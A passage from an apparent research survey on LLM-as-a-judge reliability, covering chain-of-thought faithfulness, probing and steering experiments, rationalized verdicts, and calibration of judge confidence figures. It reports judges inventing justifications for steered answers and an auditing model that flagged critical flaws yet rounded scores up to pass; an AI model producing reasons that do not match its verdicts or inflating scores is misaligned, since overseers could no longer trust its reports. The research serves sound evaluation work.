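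If a model reaches an answer immediately and its reasoning then confirms it, a probe will predict the final answer perfectly, so successful prediction doesn't show that the reasoning played no part in the answer. Cox and colleagues therefore also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes. Their vector was the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. Adding it flipped answers more often than adding a random vector of the same size, and the written reasoning often changed to support the new answer. In one case, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

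However, they added the vector at every token, including the answer, so some flips may have come from the vector changing the answer word directly. The method also largely failed on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its early answer was harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped its answers hardly more often than the random vector did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out most of their answer in the chain of thought.

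*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) gives a different picture of reasoning models. It tested whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had decided to call a tool, such as a search function, before they began to reason. A probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks. The probe's prediction matched the decision at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

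Steering flipped 7% to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. When a decision flipped, the model often invented a justification for the new one. For example, when a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the unsteered Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but the steered model produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

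The steering results are also evidence that the written reasoning affected the decisions. At the strongest setting, steering flipped 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on, but only 18% to 29% with reasoning off. If the reasoning only described a decision already made, switching it off should have made little difference. The reasoning seems to have amplified the effect of steering, though a longer reply also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on.

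Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, question whether probes applied partway through a reasoning chain detect the model's final answer or only the candidate it is about to name. A chain that weighs several candidates has to name them, and just before it names one, the activations must contain that name. On synthetic puzzles, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer, and applied both just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) but the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). The final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote its answer in the conclusion, but was right 86% of the time one token before.

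The same paper contains a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, a probe could predict its final answer before the reasoning had mentioned any option, with accuracy 40 points above the baseline. The two experiments differ in model, task and probe, so Han and colleagues can't say which difference reversed the result. Their objection is also weaker against probes applied before the first word of reasoning, because the next word there isn't normally an answer.

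Models thus seem to settle on answers early when questions are easy, but often not when questions need several steps. A judge handles both kinds, but the items where its snap score and reasoned verdict disagree are not a representative sample. When an early leaning predicts the final answer almost perfectly, the two will seldom conflict. A high average rate of early commitment is therefore weak evidence about the disputed items, which are the exceptions.

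### Judges that follow a label

The most direct experiments on judge models add an irrelevant cue and test whether the verdict follows it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of summaries to compare. In most tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. One summary was labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older, extractive method. The researchers hid the labels, showed them, swapped them, or replaced them with meaningless badges.

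In the harshest test, the judge gave a verdict under swapped labels and then learned the true ones. When prompted for a verdict and a short explanation, the five judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When the prompt also listed criteria to consider, they changed 76% to 82%. They changed only 5% to 22% under a third procedure, in which they had to write notes with quotations from the texts, and then score and choose without editing the notes afterward.

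The criteria prompt is supposed to produce reasoning before the verdict, but the printed version still puts the verdict before the explanation. The result therefore looks like a contrast between verdict-first and evidence-first judging. Ties may explain some of it, since the evidence-first judges rated 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs equal, and a tie may be easier to maintain. They can't explain all of it, because the criteria prompt also produced ties on 71% to 84% of unlabelled pairs.

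It is also unclear whether the labels themselves caused the reversals. With the direct prompt, swapped labels alone hardly moved the verdicts towards the summary they favoured. A judge that is corrected after its verdict may simply treat the correction as a sign that the verdict was wrong. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and one of their measures looks unsound. They report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations a judge gave for the same verdict with and without labels. By their formula, the embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the two explanations would point about 120 to 128 degrees apart. This is hard to believe of two comments on the same summaries, since even a right angle would mean no similarity.

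Their padding test is easier to interpret. They added fluent but redundant text to one summary and measured how far the verdicts moved towards it and how many explanations echoed the cue, for example by praising the extra length as detail:

| Prompt | Shift of verdicts towards the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Criteria listed | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
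| Evidence first | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

Somebody who reads that a summary won because it was "more detailed" can't tell from those words that the padding made the difference.

### Score first or reasons first

An explanation placed after the score can't have produced it, so changing the order of the two is a simple test of whether the reasons affect the score. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tried it on 25 sets of flawed dialogues, which four OpenAI models rated from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). These are the average scores of two versions of GPT-4, with the same output format throughout:

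| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

Asking the older model for reasons after the score made almost no difference to its average score, while asking for them first raised it by two points. The reasons were similar in both orders, so nearly the same criticism accompanied a 3 when the score came first and a 5 when the reasons did. For the newer model, the order barely mattered. Its score rose by about a point even when the prompt required reasons only after the score. The model had not yet written any reasons when it gave that score, so the prompt alone must have caused the rise, apart from sampling noise.

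Chen and colleagues had no human scores to compare with, so their results show that order can matter but not which order is better. Both models are also long out of date.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B judged whether medical and scientific answers met individual criteria. The judges wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. In five of eight settings, they were most accurate when they wrote the critique after the verdict. Compared with writing the critique first, this order made them more likely to recognise a criterion that the answer met, but also more likely to pass one that it didn't meet. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique can anchor the verdict that follows it.

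Part of this fits the earlier finding that a judge gains little from reasoning when it only has to compare an answer with something in its prompt. But the labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people. GPT-OSS-20B is also trained to reason before it replies, so it may have reasoned before giving a verdict, even when the verdict opens its reply.

The same study used GPT-OSS-120B to check whether each critique supported its verdict. Critiques written after the verdict fit it better than critiques written before it in seven of eight settings. Rationalization would produce this pattern, since a judge that writes its critique second only has to defend a verdict it has already given. A close fit between reasons and verdict is therefore poor evidence that the reasons produced the verdict, and can even be a sign that they did not.

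### Critiques that contradict their scores

A mismatch between the written reasons and the score is more informative than a match. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a language model that audited 23 research packages in which the researchers had planted flaws. The model flagged one type of flaw as critical in 22 of the packages, but didn't lower its score on the relevant dimension as far as the marking scheme required. In 17 packages, it also rounded its overall average up just far enough to clear the threshold for acceptance.

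In such a case the judge model identified the problem in its written reasons but did not account for it in the number it gave. The paper recommends that language models produce only the findings and that a program calculate the verdict from them.

A verdict that contradicts its own critique can hide a dispute or create a false one. Suppose the snap score favours A, the critique describes a fatal error in A and none in B, and the final verdict is A. The snap score and the verdict agree, so nobody will record a dispute, although the critique points to B. If the snap score and the critique both favour A but the verdict is B, the apparent dispute may be only a slip in the last line. It is therefore worth checking that the verdict follows from the critique before treating an item as disputed or agreed.

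### How much the measured rate depends on the detector

Published faithfulness rates range widely, partly because researchers use different detectors. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave twelve open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Young counted the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged the hint, and applied three detectors to the same texts:

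- A search for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what "the professor suggested", found 74.4% of the chains faithful.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the remaining cases, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and wasn't just mentioned in passing, gave 69.7%.

The gap was largest for hints that encouraged the model to defer to someone's opinion, where the combined method gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. The two disagreed on 885 of these cases, and the combined method gave the more favorable result in 883. The choice of detector also changed which models appeared trustworthy. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the combined method and seventh by Claude.

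These models were answering questions, but the ambiguity applies to judges too. If an experimenter pads answer B, a judge might write "B is longer and also more accurate." A phrase search would count this as an admission that length mattered. A stricter detector might not, because the sentence doesn't link length to the verdict. Even a perfect detector would show only whether the written reasons acknowledge the planted cue's influence, and real disputed items rarely have a known cue to look for.

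### What a disagreement shows about the reasoning

For a disputed item, there is a tempting shortcut that avoids detectors altogether:

1. A pure rationalizer settles on its snap verdict and always defends it.
2. On this item, the reasoned verdict differs from the snap verdict.
3. So the judge wasn't purely rationalizing, and the reasoning did some work.

If the first premise holds, the judge wasn't defending its snap verdict. But that doesn't show that the reasoning helped change the verdict, because something else may have changed it.

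The reasoning prompt may have changed the judge's early answer. The judge could then have settled on B before writing anything and rationalized it, even though the bare prompt would have led it to A. The newer GPT-4 in the dialogue study shows that this can happen, since its score moved by about a point when the prompt merely announced a request for reasons. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found a far larger difference between modes in a task where an assistant decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, the same model interrupted at only 23.2% of those moments, but it missed 57.9% of the moments when speaking would have helped, up from 2.6%.

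That looks like a different policy, but something other than the content of the reasoning may have changed it. Mendi and Bent warn that removing the reasoning also changes the model's mode, so we can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. But they also found that the decision became readable to their probes during the chain of reasoning, which suggests that the text did contribute in this task.

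Suppose the snap verdict is A and the reasoned verdict is B. One way to test whether the written reasons caused the change is to keep the reasoning prompt, put three dots in place of the reasoning, and read the verdict probabilities at that point. If B is already ahead, the prompt is enough to explain the change. If A is ahead, and B wins only after the full reasoning, the reasoning probably made the difference. Because this is a forced read, it has the weakness described earlier, that a judge that has not yet settled on a verdict may just favour the answer shown first. The test therefore has to be run with the answers in both orders, and a verdict that follows the position rather than the answer should count as no result.

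Sampling is another possible cause, and it undermines the first premise. A rationalizer may draw a verdict at random in its opening sentence and then defend it, even if another verdict was more likely. In the worked pair, the snap score gave B a probability of 0.38. A judge that drew its verdict from those odds and wrote a persuasive case for it would end in B in 38% of its chains, without needing any real reasoning. Girrbach and colleagues found sampled grades unstable enough to make this a practical concern.

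Repeated runs help here. Six of the ten chains favoured B, which is compatible with such a judge. A result of nine out of ten would not be compatible, since such a judge would favour B nine or more times in only about one of every 900 sets of ten chains.

There is also a check for a whole dataset. If the judge only drew verdicts from its snap probabilities and defended them, the expected number of disputes would be

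expected disputes = Σ over items of (1 − probability of the verdict the snap score favours)

If the reasoned verdicts were random draws from the snap score's probabilities, 1,000 items with an average probability of 0.88 for the favoured verdict would produce about 120 disputes. If a single run of the reasoning prompt also produces about 120, that count is no evidence that reasoning contributed anything. If it produces 250, or if the disputes often fall on items where the snap score was near certain, random draws can't explain them, and the prompt or the written reasoning must have had an effect.

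A bias in the reasoning is harder to rule out. The written text may have changed the verdict, but because of something irrelevant to quality. A bias that reasoning strengthens would explain why the two readings differ, whereas one of equal strength in both would tend to push them towards the same answer. In the padding test, the prompt with listed criteria moved verdicts towards the longer summary more than the direct prompt did, possibly because "completeness" was one of the criteria. When a reasoned verdict overturns the snap score in favour of the longer or more confident answer, the obvious test is to trim the padding or tone down the wording and run the judge again.

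The first premise also describes an extreme that few judges are likely to reach. Even on anachronisms, where a probe could predict the answers almost perfectly in advance, a mistake planted in the reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers. Most judges probably rationalize on some items and reason their way to a verdict on others. Once these alternatives are ruled out, a disagreement can show that writing the chain changed the verdict on that item, but not that the judge's stated reason caused the change or that the new verdict is better.

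### What unfaithful reasons mean for trust

Unfaithful reasoning is weaker evidence about which answer is better. If a judge would have written an equally fluent defence of A, the fluency of its defence of B is no evidence that B is better. However, a person can still check specific claims without knowing what caused the verdict. If the judge's reasons include the claim that A's total is wrong, someone can add up the figures. A wrong total counts against A even if the judge preferred B for its layout.

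A vague reason, such as greater clarity or depth, can't be checked in the same way. Its value depends much more on whether it produced the verdict, so it deserves less weight when that is in doubt.

A verdict can be right even if the written reasons didn't produce it, as when a judge model selects the better answer immediately and generates a justification afterwards. Measuring the reasoned verdict's accuracy therefore requires labelled items, and the gains on mathematics without a reference answer are real whether or not the reasoning chains were faithful.

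Rationalization matters more when the snap score and the reasoned verdict agree. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of pairs and be right on 94% of those (0.64 / 0.68), so agreement would be a strong reason for confidence. If the reasoning always rationalized the snap score, the two would agree on every pair and be right on 80%, so agreement would be no reason for extra confidence.

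If the judge rationalizes on 70% of pairs and reasons independently on the other 30%, with the same accuracy on both, the snap score and the reasoned verdict would agree on about 90% of all pairs. When they agreed, they would be right 83% of the time, barely more often than either alone. All the disagreements would come from the 30% where the judge reasoned independently.

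## How far each confidence figure can be believed

When the snap score and the reasoned verdict conflict, the more confident one isn't necessarily the one to trust. In the worked pair, the judge gave A a snap probability of 0.62 and B a probability of 0.999 after reasoning. If asked, it might also have written that it was 90% sure of B. These three figures are produced in different ways, and the same value, such as 0.9, isn't equally reliable in each.

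Bad calibration is a less serious fault than bad discrimination, because it can be corrected by using labelled items to rescale the confidence figures. If right and wrong verdicts all get 0.95, no rescaling will separate them.

Most of the research is on models that answer questions rather than models that judge answers. A judge's verdict is usually a single letter, so results for multiple-choice questions are the most likely to apply to judges, and results for trivia or long mathematics problems need more caution.

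### What the early studies found

Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that the probabilities a language model gives to multiple-choice options are often well calibrated. They also tested a method called P(True), which asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "true".

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that, in chat models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of the answers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that stated confidence was usually too high and that agreement among several sampled answers was a better guide. Kim and Kang also cite a study by Ni et al. (2024) in which token probabilities did better on less common questions.

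All four studies tested question answering, but they used different models, prompts and measures, so their conclusions could all be correct for the conditions each study tested.

### How the measurement can pick the winner

Kim and Kang found that the winner can change even when the answers stay the same. In the experiment described earlier, they fixed each model's answer and changed only the text before it. The stated confidence was fixed too, so only the token probability could move. These are averages over 20 combinations of model and dataset:

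| Confidence figure | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after a bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

By AUROC, stated confidence does better than the token probability read after a bare question but worse than the one read after the original prompt. The ranking therefore depends on the prompt, so testing only one prompt would be misleading.

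The average ECE of the token probability hardly changes with the prompt, because large increases and decreases in individual combinations nearly cancel out. In a typical combination, changing the prompt moved the gap between the two figures by 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself (0.304). This happens mostly because the answers' average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. If a model is right 60% of the time, the lower average is 45 points too low and the higher one only 13 points too high. If it is right 30% of the time, the lower average is 15 points too low and the higher one 43 points too high. How well calibrated a token probability appears can therefore depend on how hard the questions are.

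The better figure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by ECE and in 8 by AUROC, counting only changes that the confidence intervals support.

The most useful result for judges comes from a smaller test in which the models saw the options and answered with a letter. Which confidence figure had the better AUROC never changed in this test, and the average shift was only 0.043. The bare prompt already asked for only a letter, as a snap prompt does. Ranking verdicts by snap probability is therefore probably less fragile than ranking free answers. Calibration was less stable. For Qwen3.5-9B, one of the five models, the gap in ECE still moved by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

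Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability under the prompt that will be used in practice. So a judge's calibration result for one prompt doesn't apply to another, even if both ask for the same letter.

### Why a base model can be calibrated

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, before any tuning for chat. Its probabilities often match its accuracy, which is surprising because nobody trains it to estimate how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation.

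A model's confidence can be measured over meanings rather than tokens, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. One method draws 50 replies to a question, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. For a one-letter verdict, this share estimates the letter's probability, so a base model's snap score is a special case of this measure.

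Suppose that, on a certain set of questions, a base model puts 0.7 of its probability on its favourite answer but is right on only 60% of them. Training minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. The model could lower its loss on these questions by cutting its favourite answer to 0.6 and scaling the others up. It would save

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023

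per question. This is a small saving, but it takes only a simple rule: whenever the confidence is 0.7, reduce it to 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, for which they have partial theoretical support but no full proof.

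The rule is easy to learn only if the language model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up at each answer. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first word. It needs to know how likely it is to give each answer, but not which answer is right.

This condition usually holds for a question about a capital city. It fails for a long calculation because the model can't predict the result before working through it. Reasoning improves accuracy by reaching answers the model couldn't have given immediately, but this also removes the mechanism that kept the model calibrated.

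Much chat tuning also removes the mechanism, because it rewards replies that people or programs prefer, and a model earns no extra reward for matching its probabilities to its accuracy. Tuning that only imitates example replies still uses cross-entropy, so the theory gives no reason to expect the same damage.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. Many chat-tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and one tuned only on example replies were fairly well calibrated, while one also trained on preferences between replies was much worse.

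Reasoning had a less expected effect on mathematics, where base models that reasoned were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in far fewer than 100% of the samples. Chat-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

The researchers also tested the condition itself by training a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted this distribution closely, the model tended to be well calibrated. In principle, somebody could run this test on an open-weight judge without knowing the correct answers.

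All of this evidence comes from question answering. Nearly every judge is a chat-tuned model, so the theory gives no reason to trust its uncorrected snap probability, though it doesn't show that the probability is wrong either. The results on reasoning apply to the vote share across chains, such as the six out of ten for B in the worked pair. B would be right more than 60% of the time if this judge behaved like a base model on school mathematics, and less than 60% of the time if it behaved like a chat model on harder problems.

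### How much chat tuning inflates a one-letter answer

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the damage on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They compared the base and tuned versions of six models and read the probabilities of the four letters, much as one reads a snap score. They also ran the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. The figures are ECE:

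| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average accuracy rose by about 5 points from the first column to the last, while ECE more than tripled. The tuned models therefore picked the right answer more often, but their confidence figures matched their accuracy less closely. After tuning, the larger model in each family had a lower ECE than the smaller one, but ECE still ranged from 0.109 to 0.245 across the three larger models.

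Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a judge directly in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They asked Qwen3.8-27B whether answers were correct and read the verdict from its token probabilities, which had an ECE of 0.133 on mathematics, 0.199 on instruction-following and 0.211 on code. They both work for FuturixAI, which builds a competing kind of judge, so they had an interest in the token probabilities doing badly. But the errors are similar in size to those on MMLU.

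### A probability read after the reasoning

The post-reasoning probability should be the best informed of the three figures, since the judge has finished reasoning by then. Xu tried to use it to check whether a fact-checking judge had almost answered that the evidence conflicts, but the attempt failed twice.

Xu first made the judge answer with a single letter. After the chosen letter, the most likely tokens were punctuation marks and fragments of words. The other three verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, which means each had a probability of less than one in 20 billion. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, which is trained to reason before it replies, so even this letter may have come after some reasoning.

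The next attempt used the judge's normal output, in which the reasoning comes before the verdict, and produced the near-certain probabilities reported earlier. "Conflicting" was the second most likely verdict in only one of 279 responses.

The probability a judge model assigns to its verdict after writing out its reasoning mostly measures how clearly the reasoning already indicates that verdict. The uncertainty lies earlier, in the reasoning itself, where the judge could have reached a different conclusion, and it is spread over many tokens.

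Xu has other evidence that the judges had noticed the conflicts. In a separate test, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. When gpt-oss-120b wrongly picked a side, its list included evidence for the other side in 27 of 58 cases. Two other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, got a fresh prompt that asked only whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 claims where it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. So a judge can give a verdict token near-certain probability even when it can find plenty of contrary evidence if asked.

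A confidence figure that hardly varies, like the constant 0.999 in the earlier example, can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and the little variation that remains may mislead. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) also reports verdict probabilities above 0.999, and with Qwen3.5 judges, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

### Stated confidence and its favourite numbers

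A model produces token probabilities with every answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, but it has to be asked to state its confidence. The main advantage of asking is that it works with every model, including the commercial ones that return no token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) investigates whether models read the figure off those probabilities or evaluate the answer separately. According to Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the paper found that the model assesses its answer while writing it, and that this assessment accounts for differences in stated confidence that the token probabilities don't explain.

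Much of that information is lost when models state their confidence, because they keep writing the same few numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight different values over the whole dataset, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. The same clustering appeared on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether or not the models reasoned first.

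Clustered confidence figures make it hard to set a threshold. On the film reviews, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant setting aside 39.7%, because no confidence values fell between those two cutoffs.

Their remedy is to read the probabilities of the digits instead of the printed number:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

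Suppose a judge prints "95", with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 in the tens place, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 in the units place. The formula gives 10 × (6.3 + 2.4) + 4, or 91%. Another judgment that also printed "95" might come out at 94%, so the formula can rank two judgments that would otherwise tie. It treats the digits as independent, which is only approximately true, and a reply of "100" needs separate handling because its first digit is in the hundreds place.

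On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and setting aside 28.1% of labels was enough for 98% accuracy. The averages over all four datasets show a more modest gain:

| Figure, Qwen3-32B | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 |
| Stated confidence as printed | 0.661 | 0.235 |
| Stated confidence from digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 |
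| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 |

Reading the token probabilities of the digits breaks ties and allows finer thresholds, but it barely changes calibration or discrimination, and those probabilities are unavailable for many of the models whose users depend on stated confidence. Agreement among samples did worst here, which contrasts with Xiong and colleagues' result. With only four samples, the share that agree can take very few values, and a model that nearly always repeats its label will show full agreement on wrong labels too.

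Reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers got high figures. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised badly calibrated confidence. This lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC, because its stated confidence moved closer to its average accuracy but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. When the model went from an easier set of problems to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its mean confidence by only 9.7%. ECE and AUROC both improved only with an extra round of training on examples with a wide spread of confidence values.

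In small models, stated confidence can be almost worthless. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B gave its maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of its first token, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread, had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions, so the logits contained information about uncertainty that was missing from the stated confidence.

### Overconfidence in its own answers

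Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They put the same answer to an MMLU question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Averaged over the six models, confidence was 16 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn when measured with P(True), 18 points higher when the model wrote a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

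Moving the answer into the user's turn before asking for confidence lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method. Some of this gain comes from the design of the test. The models rated all four options of each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and lowering confidence in every answer would have improved ECE. The same change could make a judge that is right 85% of the time underconfident.

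The same test design explains why stated percentages look so bad in their results. For every tuned model in the chat format, the ECE of the percentages was between 0.41 and 0.71, far above that of the letter probabilities. But the letter probabilities have to add up to 1, while a model that rates each option separately can give all four 90%. Likewise, a judge's snap probabilities for A and B always sum to 1, but if asked separately how likely each is to be the better answer, the judge may well say 80% for both.

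When Kim and Kang's models had got a question wrong, they also gave their own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The results on answers from elsewhere matter even more for judging, since rating a supplied answer is a simple form of grading. The models gave the correct answer more confidence than a plausible wrong one in only 32% of pairs, the same confidence in 46%, and less in 22%. If ties count as half, they picked the correct answer 55% of the time. Correct answers got an average of 5.6 points more confidence than wrong ones, while writing the same correct answer in its more usual form added 11.4 points.

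None of these experiments tested a judge's confidence in its verdict, but the same overconfidence is likely because the verdict is the judge's own statement. The result also depends on how the request is worded, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* tried several ranges and phrasings to find the best-calibrated one.

Xu's fact-checking study tested a panel of judges, two Claude models and GPT-4o-mini, that returned a confidence with each verdict. Claude models give no token probabilities, so the models must have stated these figures themselves. On 100 claims with clear evidence, the panel was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.07. On claims with conflicting evidence, it wrongly picked a side 28 times, with an average confidence of 0.902, compared with 0.933 for its right verdicts on clear claims. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.90 would have removed 12 of those 28 errors, along with 13 of the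 78 right verdicts. The confidence figure therefore carries some information, but this threshold would have missed more than half of the errors, even though the panel was well calibrated on clear claims.

Stated confidence may be less useful in newer judges. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies judges that check whether a text is faithful to its source. In earlier models, the stated confidence carried a signal about faithfulness that the yes-or-no verdict did not. In post-2025 flagship models, this extra signal shrinks towards zero, so their confidence would seldom justify overruling the verdict.

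### How often confident verdicts flip

A confidence figure can also be tested without labels, by changing something in the item that shouldn't matter and seeing which verdicts flip. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models this way. These are mostly language models further trained to return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, so their output resembles a snap score. The researchers swapped the two answers, added fake citations, claimed that most people preferred one answer, or rewrote an answer in an emotional tone.

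In most of the tests, confidence was a good guide to stability. The flip rate was 30% for verdicts with a probability below 0.6 and 3% for those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip. If these models are a fair guide to ordinary snap scores, a snap probability of 0.62 in a dispute is a weak preference that a trivial change might reverse, but anyone who wants to overrule one of 0.95 should explain it first.

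The two exceptions were rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone and adding a fake citation to it, both of which flipped even confident verdicts. The emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The confidence figure didn't predict these errors, presumably because the tone or citation strongly influenced the judge without making it less certain.

Calibration and bias were separate problems. On everyday questions, D1 had an expected calibration error of 0.07, among the lowest, and Solar Decide had the highest at 0.25. Solar Decide was 90% sure on average but right 67% of the time. It still showed bias in the fewest tests, though several of its results were inconclusive because its verdicts varied so much between runs.

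Calibration also changed with the material, so a judge that is overconfident on one dataset can be well calibrated on another. On questions with definite answers, Solar's ECE was only 0.03. Kev 4B was right on 99% of those questions but had an ECE of 0.20, so its average confidence was only about 0.8.

Flips are also related to accuracy. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges were right on 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it flipped. Accuracy on flipped pairs always averages 50% over the two orders, because the judge is right in exactly one of them. The stable verdicts are a better reason for caution, since three or four in ten of them were wrong.

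*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests eighteen judges on pairs shown in both orders and records what share of the flips, where the verdict changes with the order, came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. The same measure can be used to test a particular judge. If the share is high, the judge's confidence does not protect against position bias. The count has to exclude unreadable replies, because they have no confidence to record.

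### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling fits a simple curve that turns a judge's raw figure into a probability that matches its accuracy on labelled items. A common version, Platt scaling, has two parameters:

new probability = σ(a × log-odds of old probability + b)

σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. If a is 0.72 and b is 0, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.83 and one of 0.62 becomes 0.59. As long as a is positive, rescaling keeps the confidence figures in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC.

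Agnihotri and Kapoor had Qwen3.8-27B judge 16,548 steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong and read its token probabilities. Rescaling those probabilities with 100 labelled solutions cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.211 to 0.015. The AUROC, which here measures how well the probabilities separate correct steps from wrong ones, stayed at 0.940. The judge already ranked the steps well, so only the scale of its probabilities needed correcting.

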